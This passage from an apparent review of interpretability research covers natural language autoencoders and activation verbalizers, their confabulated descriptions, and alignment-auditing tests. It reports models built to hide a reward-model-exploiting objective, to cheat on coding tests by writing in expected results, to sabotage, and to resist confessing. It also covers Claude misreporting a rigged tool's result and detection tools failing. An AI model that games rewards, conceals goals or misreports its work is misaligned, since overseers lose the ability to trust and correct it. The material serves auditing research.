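| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Both halves of the table can be true because picking the right continuation out of ten takes only the gist of the text and perhaps its last few words. For example, one source text gave a musician's stage name and real name. The description correctly conveyed that the text ended by giving someone's real name, but the three names it gave were all invented.

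"Unsupported" is a slightly harsher standard than "false". The source stops at the word where the researchers took the activation, so a correct claim about what the target was planning to write next might count as unsupported. But this doesn't excuse invented names and quotations, and the study's examples suggest there are many.

The two studies differ on whether training makes the explanations worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The later study retrained autoencoders for three open models and combined unsupported claims and writing defects into one index, which rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The studies used different models and judges, so both findings may be right. Neither gives reason to expect that a higher FVE will make the explanations more truthful.

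### A deliberately false start

In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, Zhang and Turner tested how much it matters whether the warm start is true. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start. For the other, they asked Claude to write *implausible* descriptions of what the model might be thinking, and used those instead.

After the warm start, the autoencoder with the false start had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary one. Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the difference, and the two finished at 0.68 and 0.70. Yet 99.3% of the claims from the autoencoder with the false start were still implausible. Only 7.6% of the ordinary one's claims were plausible at the end, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

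Claude's false descriptions could still be enough to rebuild an activation because they usually quoted the last words of the source correctly, and those words carry much of the information. When Zhang and Turner kept only the final paragraph of Claude's ordinary descriptions, which is about the last word, the FVE still reached 0.67. The reconstructor may also have learned which falsehoods tend to go with which texts.

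Training removes some kinds of nonsense. In another run, every description in the warm start ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning eliminated the sentence within 100 rounds, because a sentence that never changes can't help to tell one activation from another. But a false claim that varies with the activation can help, so the reward doesn't tend to remove it.

Dingeto tested how much individual claims matter in descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and recording whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a related check, a topic known to be in the activation showed up only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a whole description also did little harm, but masking its content words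 ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction score seems to depend on the overall subject and very little on particular facts.

### The target's knowledge or the verbalizer's own

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the target model, because the verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own. If it can tell from an activation that the text mentions Paris, it can add "capital of France" from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, devised tests to separate what the verbalizer gets from the activations from what it already knows. They call information *privileged* if it can be learned from the target model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

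Earlier researchers had evaluated verbalizers with questions such as which currency a country uses. In their first test, Li and colleagues gave a language model the input text and the question, but no access to the target's activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, it answered 64% correctly, the same as the better of two verbalizers. With Ministral-8B, it answered 68% correctly, compared with 61% for the verbalizer. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer has read anything from inside the target.

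In the second test, a network trained to recover the input text from the activations produced a reconstruction, and a language model answered from it. When the network could use the activations at every word, this method matched the verbalizer on most of the tasks. A verbalizer could therefore do well just by working out what the target model had read.

The third test uses facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues wrote biographies of invented people, with details such as country and favourite food, and trained the target on them. In one version, the facts fitted the stereotypes that go with each name, and the better verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. In a second version, they shuffled the facts among the people, and the same verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. In a third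 version, the names and the facts were both made up, and both verbalizers scored zero.

They then taught the made-up facts to each verbalizer and compared its scores when the target had and had not learned them. A verbalizer that reports the target's knowledge should score higher when the target knows the facts. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, one verbalizer scored about 35% when both models had learned them and 37% when only the verbalizer had. The other scored about 24% and 27%. Guessing accounts for some of these correct answers, since each question had at most ten possible answers. The verbalizers' answers evidently did not depend on what the target knew.

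These results have limits. A simple probe on the target's activations did no better than the verbalizers, so the verbalizers may have missed the facts because the activations didn't hold them in an easily readable form. The models were also small, and the verbalizers predate natural language autoencoders.

Denamganaï ran a comparable test on the released autoencoders, using the hints from Anthropic's 2025 experiment. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. In some cases a hint changed its answer, and in the control cases the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. Transcripts from the two groups look alike, and one can tell them apart only by running the model without the hint. A judge then decided from the autoencoder's description whether the hint had caused the answer.

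A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. No judge that read them closed more than 8% of the gap between an uninformed score and a perfect one. This is discouraging because auditors hope to use verbalizers to find exactly this kind of unstated cause of an answer.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a philosophical account of these failures. A description must identify an activation to rebuild it, but can do so while being wrong about what the activation does. In the paper's example, a description lists words that trigger a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then says the state's purpose is to make bad news gentler. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the purpose, or replacing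 it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the reconstruction score. Yet the stated purpose is the explanation that a safety researcher would quote.

An intervention can distinguish a true account of a model's thinking from a false one. Researchers at Anthropic asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played some other role, the replacement should not have changed the answer to California's capital.

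Denamganaï found the same split between identifying and describing in an experiment where judges read a description of an activation and chose between short accounts of the conversation it came from. In one condition, the wrong accounts belonged to other conversations, and in the other, they were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed. Using descriptions of Qwen's activations, a language model judge ranked the true account above 86% of the accounts from other conversations, but above only 61.5% of the altered copies. It scored 56.3% on the altered copies even with the description of an unrelated activation, because the wording of the accounts gave some clues. With the right description, the judge therefore made up (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or about 12%, of the gap between 56.3% and a perfect score. The figure for Gemma was about 25%. A judge that read the transcript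 itself made up 92 to 100% of the gap.

In some experiments, the content of a description does predict what the model will do. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the autoencoder's description indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

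In a second experiment, the researchers told Opus that even numbers would earn a reward and asked it for an odd one. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, and it gave odd numbers more often. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment because the edit did not contain the new answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

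Šekrst and Geld accept that the words in a description can point to a state that affects the output, but they deny that this establishes what the state is. It could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and each would respond to the same steering. They also note that the evidence came from the steering, not the reconstruction score. That seems right, and it means the rabbit result supports the rabbit description but not descriptions that nobody has tested by steering.

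The claims that matter most for safety are the hardest to test. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The measure also moved in the expected direction when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic or steered the model's internal sense of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern. The evidence supports using the measure to compare sets of prompts, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't settle whether the state amounts to a belief.

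Another defence is that descriptions become more informative with training, although the reward does not directly encourage this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw improvement on five tests of whether a reader could recover known facts, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on classification. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* describes a stricter test with pairs of near-identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The researchers measured the probability a judge gave to the right answer when it saw the matching description, and divided it by the probability when it saw the other text's description. Early in training, the typical ratio rose from about 2 or 3 to between 3 and 11, so the descriptions carry specific information beyond the topic. But better identification would also raise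 the ratio, and the share of unsupported claims was growing at the same time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one by one and found that removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. This suggests that the reward favours truth at least slightly. However, the effect was noisy, and removing false claims related to the text hurt more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about the model's thinking.

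### Training for truer descriptions

One way to improve the descriptions is to change the reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* identifies a case where the usual reward gives no credit for a true and useful statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor must return a single vector of length 1. If it guesses north, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Without the description, the same guess would give errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 for north, south, east and west. These also average 2, so the description receives no reward.

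The researchers' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between north and east, the words "north or south" now rule out east, so the verbalizer is rewarded for them. In three open models, this kept most of the gain in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported claims and writing defects. The remedy is partial because the new reward still favours text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the source supports it.

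Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction, but the verbalizer raised its score by merging and repackaging sentences. A separate audit found no increase in the share of claims that affected the reconstruction.

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. The developer chooses certain facts in advance and trains the target so that small added linear predictors can recover those facts from its activations. In the synthetic setting, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Results were weaker on real text with Pythia-160M. A new verbalizer got the chosen content right 44 to 46% of the time, but almost never did in a control.

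The probe may be the more useful product, since it can check the verbalizer's claims without relying on its prose. Dingeto had an adversary rewrite descriptions to include lies while keeping a high reconstruction score. The adversary avoided about 87% of the penalty the lies would normally incur. A probe on the specially trained model still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. But this protects only the facts the developer thought to choose, and a developer looking for a hidden goal doesn't know beforehand what it is.

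## Testing explanation methods on models with a known answer

Nobody knows beforehand why an ordinary model behaves as it does, so there is usually nothing to check an explanation against. In a known-answer test, researchers build a fact, a bug or a motive into a model, run an explanation method on it, and see whether the output reveals what they built in. The earlier tests of sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features use the same idea on a small scale.

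Such a test also needs a comparison. If an investigator could have found a hidden motive just by questioning the model, finding it with an explanation tool doesn't show that the tool helped. Most recent tests therefore measure *uplift*, the investigator's success rate with the tool minus the rate without it.

### Planted bugs in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using images with every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background. Without this check, an explanation might fail to show that reliance only because the network had never learned it.

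One study tested 15 attribution methods on a model with a known bug, its reliance on image backgrounds. It compared each method's map of an image with two answer keys. The first key gave all the importance to the background, and the second also weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the second key. Against the first, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1, including VarGrad, which had the highest score against the second key. Knowing the bug therefore doesn't settle what a correct explanation of it looks like, and a key made partly from a method's own output will inflate that method's score.

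The maps were less useful for other bugs. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, the map for one of those images looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the right label. Guided backpropagation and related methods also failed to reveal that a network's upper layers had been reset to random values, as in the earlier sanity checks.

In a separate study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw its predictions along with attribution maps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. With three different attribution methods, the median ratings for a classifier that relied on backgrounds were 2, 2 and 3, against 4, 4 and 3 for a sound one. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the classifier. The testers firmly rejected a classifier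 trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong, which they could have seen without the maps.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained it to do whatever it believed would score highly with its reward model, a program that grades a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of this training. The model first read invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. It then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

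Four teams investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder was one of the techniques that led teams to it. But four teams are too few to measure what a tool contributes, because they differ in skill and none of them can repeat the exercise after learning the answer.

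AI agents can repeat this kind of test as often as necessary. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the model's hidden objective in 13% of runs. The rate rose to 42% when another program ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic considered the interpretability tools and the data search essential. However, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder worked partly as a complicated way to search the training data.

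They repeated the exercise with a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, both trained only on generic text. Their agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the original exercise. A run counted as a success only if its report established that the model knew reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon, so noticing the chocolate was not enough.

Agents with no access to training data could find the root cause when they had the natural language autoencoder, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. The natural language autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder did not help them. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these conditions. Its features picked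 out individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

This is the best result so far for a verbalizer in a known-answer test, but it doesn't establish that the verbalizer read the motive from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already contained the Oxford study. That is a serious worry because Li and colleagues found that verbalizers answer from their own knowledge. One possible control is to run the same verbalizer on activations from an unaltered Haiku. If it still mentioned the study, the information would be coming from the verbalizer's own weights.

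The choice of layer also helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one just before the middle of the network because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Autoencoders trained on a later layer, the depth used in most of their other experiments, often described individual biases but never the reward model. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

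### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

Testing a tool on one planted motive can't show how it performs in general. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder training had the model imitate evasive answers, and the stronger training also penalised confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

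The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one other tool in most conditions. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
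| Having the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were ways of questioning the model more thoroughly. "White-box" tools, which read or change activations, did worse, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The next table averages the results of five of them: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which turns a middle layer's activations directly into word predictions) and activation oracles (verbalizers that answer questions about activations).

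| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These averages include honesty steering, which made results worse throughout, so they understate how much the better tools helped. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

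One exception was a model that argued against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example from several hundred tool-model pairs, and on the same model the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two prompting tools.

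A poor score can also result from how the agent uses a tool's output. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder returned features for the input format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool supplies relevant evidence but the agent ignores it, misreads it or cannot pick it out from the noise.

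### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get known answers for natural behaviour. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users, and looks for surprising behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a piece of code that included a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

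In this test, another model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers then make the edit and measure the change. They count the claim that the edit changes the behaviour as true if the frequency changes by at least 50 points and false if it changes by at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three predictors.

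| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor. The same was true for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers let the predictor use the tools more or less often.

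The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus became more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated the causal link between them for only 3 of 479 true claims.

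A plausible description can mislead. In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc" because it was copying the default setting of an unrelated tool, the only place the name appeared in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned listing famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Changing it actually eliminated the behaviour.

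CHIVE let the predictor read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This ruled out steering, which provided the best evidence for verbalizers' descriptions. CHIVE also tested only behaviours with causes that an edit to the prompt could remove, and a hidden goal may have no such cause. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but argue that failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for harder questions. Nobody knows how much better the tools could have done, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

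Defenders of natural language autoencoders can reply that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which an auditor then tests by other means. To examine this use, Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with their autoencoder, described them without the causes, and asked two older Claude models for five guesses at the cause each time. The cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every behaviour, including the Russian replies to English prompts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an investigator should ask a language model for guesses before crediting a tool with a discovery.

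### Traces of the planting

A planted behaviour may be easy to find because of the training used to plant it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 altered models with the originals. They ran each pair of models on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, or pieces of words. When they translated these averages into words, the results often revealed the planted subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top results included "culinary". When they added the average difference to the model's activations as it wrote, its output resembled the training data.

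An agent with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues treat this success as a warning, because training on a single subject seems to push the activations towards that subject whatever the model is reading. A behaviour that emerged from broad, varied training might leave no such trace.

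This could explain why tools that do well on planted behaviours failed on CHIVE. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an activation oracle can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of Gemma's error about the function was in the prompt, and was one of many things the model was representing.

Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects whether the quirk is detected. They gave small models, of about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers instead worked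 it into the model's normal preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers also trained ordinary models from a different family on the altered models' outputs, and the oracles identified the quirk in those models 16.3% of the time on average.

The models were too small to support sophisticated deception, and the planting method that made a quirk hardest to find varied with the quirk and the tool. Still, a researcher who plants a behaviour in only one way could report a high or a low score for the same tool, depending on the method used. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting each behaviour by several methods, matching its strength across models, and including models that learned it from another model's outputs. Mixing unrelated text into the training data is a less dependable remedy. It removed most of the traces in experiments by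 Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, however, it made the quirk harder for oracles to find in two cases, made it easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

### Whether the tool deserves the credit

Some models reveal their planted behaviour when asked, so an agent given an interpretability tool may succeed mainly by asking. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with 720 models that make decisions by a hidden rule. Some explain the rule truthfully, some give no explanation, and others confidently describe a false rule. An agent sees ten decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and predicts new ones. When the explanations were true, questioning the models worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and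 relevance patching did best. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

*Pando* and AuditBench agree about sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, but AuditBench did not include gradient-based attribution. This difference may explain why *Pando*'s results seem to conflict with those of AuditBench, where white-box tools did worst on the models with the strongest training against confession. The tools that helped in *Pando* may also be better suited to finding a rule that links inputs to decisions than to finding a motive.

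The investigator's skill is hard to separate from the tool's quality. Pooling many agents' findings more than tripled their success on the hidden objective, and in AuditBench a helper that wrote varied prompts turned three useless techniques into the three best. In CHIVE, access to the same natural language autoencoder lowered Gemini's score by 0.139 and Opus's by only 0.006. A success rate therefore reflects the combination of tool, investigator and instructions. Running the same investigator with and without the tool partly isolates the tool's effect, and repeating the comparison with several investigators shows whether the result depends on one of them. A stricter control would give the investigator the tool's real output from a model other than the one under investigation, so that any benefit from having more text to think about would appear in both conditions.

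Tests that use only altered models also can't measure false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, and an agent that makes ten guesses isn't penalised for nine wrong ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's auditing process that included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company but had not learned to hide it, and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Two is too few to measure the false alarm rate well, because a process that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

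## How to use an explanation provisionally

Known-answer tests can show that an explanation method works, but a reader can still draw a false conclusion from a correct explanation. Experiments on how people read explanations show where this happens and what a careful user has to do differently.

### Questions the explanation cannot answer

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time: SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied and the others stayed the same. The researchers asked which features had mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the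 applicant could change to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations was enough to answer all four questions.

The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. But when it did not contain the answer, they rarely said so. Instead, they assumed something about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that. Four of the nine used the sign of a SHAP score to decide in which direction the applicant should change the feature. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual had mattered most. All nine ranked features by the steepness or shape of their curves, although a steep curve shows only that changing the feature would matter, not how much its current value contributed.

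Seeing more explanations did not reliably help. When the researchers put all three on one screen, participants had the information to answer every question, but they tended to stay with the explanation they found easiest and use the others to confirm it. One participant ranked the features from the curves, saw that the SHAP scores agreed, and concluded that the curves were a valid source for the ranking. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question also left many misreadings in place, because it never told people why the earlier explanation could not be used to answer it.

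Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each saw either SHAP scores or curves and answered ten questions. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of those six that people got right.

| Help before the test | SHAP scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| A brief note on what the explanation communicates | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that told people why the explanation couldn't answer their question | 49.7% | 34.3% |
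| A chatbot that also supplied an explanation that could | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Nobody could use the chatbot during the test. People who had used the full version also did better on the questions that the explanation *could* answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell". But they still failed to recognize more than a third of the explanation's limits.

### Explanations of wrong predictions

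An explanation can also make people trust a prediction they should have rejected. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. The students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation of it. When they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% but their confidence hardly changed. After the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose.

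In a second experiment, 100 students each solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The researchers measured error recovery, the share of the AI's mistakes for which a student rejected its answer and found the right one. The 20 students who read a fluent explanation by a language model recovered from 13 of 80 mistakes (16.2%), while the 20 who saw the AI's answer together with its probability for each option recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%).

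The revised analysis compared all four kinds of AI support and found no significant difference in recovery (p = .055), even though the gap looks large. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so the two groups may have faced different mistakes. The experiment is a reason to be wary of fluent explanations of visual puzzles, but it doesn't establish that they do harm.

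A third experiment, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test, had the opposite result. Error recovery was 47.5% with a language model's explanation, 35.0% with probabilities and 27.5% with the AI's answer alone, and this time the differences were significant. Students with explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with the AI's 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a written problem. The AI also often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, which made the probabilities less useful. Even with explanations, students missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

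By contrast, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model did not improve people's average accuracy. People who saw only an AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. Explanations made people follow predictions more, but reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on correct ones. Taken together, these results may mean that an explanation helps when the reader can check it against something else, as a student can check an argument against the text of the question.

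### What provisional use means

Using an explanation provisionally means stating which claim it supports and how strongly, naming a test that could refute it, and counting it as evidence until it fails that test.

In the earlier heart disease example, a doctor saw that older patients had higher age scores. The *claim* might be that the model would predict a higher risk for a particular patient if they were ten years older. The *strength* is low, because the plot compares different patients and the model may treat age differently for each one. The *test* is to run the model on the same patient with ten years added to their age. If the predicted risk doesn't rise, the doctor drops the claim.

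Strength can sometimes be a number. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the explanation = odds before × P(explanation if the claim is true) / P(explanation if it is false).

Suppose one model in ten has a certain hidden motive, and a verbalizer mentions that motive for 60% of the models that have it and 20% of those that don't. A mention then raises the probability that a model has the motive from 10% to 25%, because it multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3. That is enough to justify an investigation, but far too little to announce a discovery. Auditors can estimate the 60% with known-answer tests, but to estimate the 20% they have to run the verbalizer on models without the motive. If they haven't done that, they can't say how strong the evidence is.

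Someone who ignores the explanation stays at 10% and loses a good lead. A disclaimer such as "this explanation may contain errors" applies equally to every claim, so it doesn't help the reader decide which ones to doubt or what result would count against them. In the online test by Xuan and colleagues, the first group had a note about what their explanation communicated but still missed most of its limits. The chatbot that worked better responded to the particular conclusion a person was trying to draw.

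### Working rules

Someone using an explanation should form a hypothesis with one method and confirm it with another. Methods fail under different conditions, so one may catch a false claim that another misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. The user had asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and told Claude to use the tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly internal features affect a particular output. They found features for "ends with 91" that were active while Claude read the question and affected its answer more than the tool's result did.

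The second method must be able to contradict the first. The interviewee who saw SHAP scores agree with the curves had not confirmed anything, because the two measure different things and their rankings could differ even if both were correct. An experiment that changes the input or the activations is usually a better check than another description, because the claim predicts a result that may not occur.

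A verbalizer's claims deserve more trust when they concern a general theme or recur across descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text supported claims about its general theme more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred across the descriptions of a text's last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, so the rule may not hold for claims about the model's thinking. Repetition is also weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer is reading similar activations and can make the same mistake each time.

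A claim that nobody asked about is stronger evidence than an answer to a leading question. If an auditor asks an activation oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. A natural language autoencoder gets the same general instruction every time, so the instruction doesn't hint at a particular answer.

The evidence required should depend on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, G the gain from acting on it if it is true, and C the cost of acting on it if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average if pG > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

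p > C / (C + G).

If a search of the training data takes an hour and finding a fault would save a net 40 hours, the search is worthwhile when the explanation has more than a 1 in 41 chance (about 2.4%) of being right, so even a doubtful detail in a description is enough to justify searching. If a doctor's wrongly stopping a treatment would do nine times as much harm as rightly stopping it would do good, the threshold rises to 90%. No verbalizer has come near that for claims about a model's reasons.

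Finally, users should repeat the tests after the developer retrains the model, because an explanation describes one set of weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their autoencoders seem to transfer well between versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. If so, the descriptions may stay just as fluent after an update makes them wrong. Users therefore have to rerun the test that could disprove the claim, not just generate a new explanation.

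### The Russian replies to English prompts

The case of Claude Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in Russian illustrates most of these rules. In one conversation, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The word was still an obvious possible cause, so the researchers replaced it with "champagne", but the model still answered in Russian.

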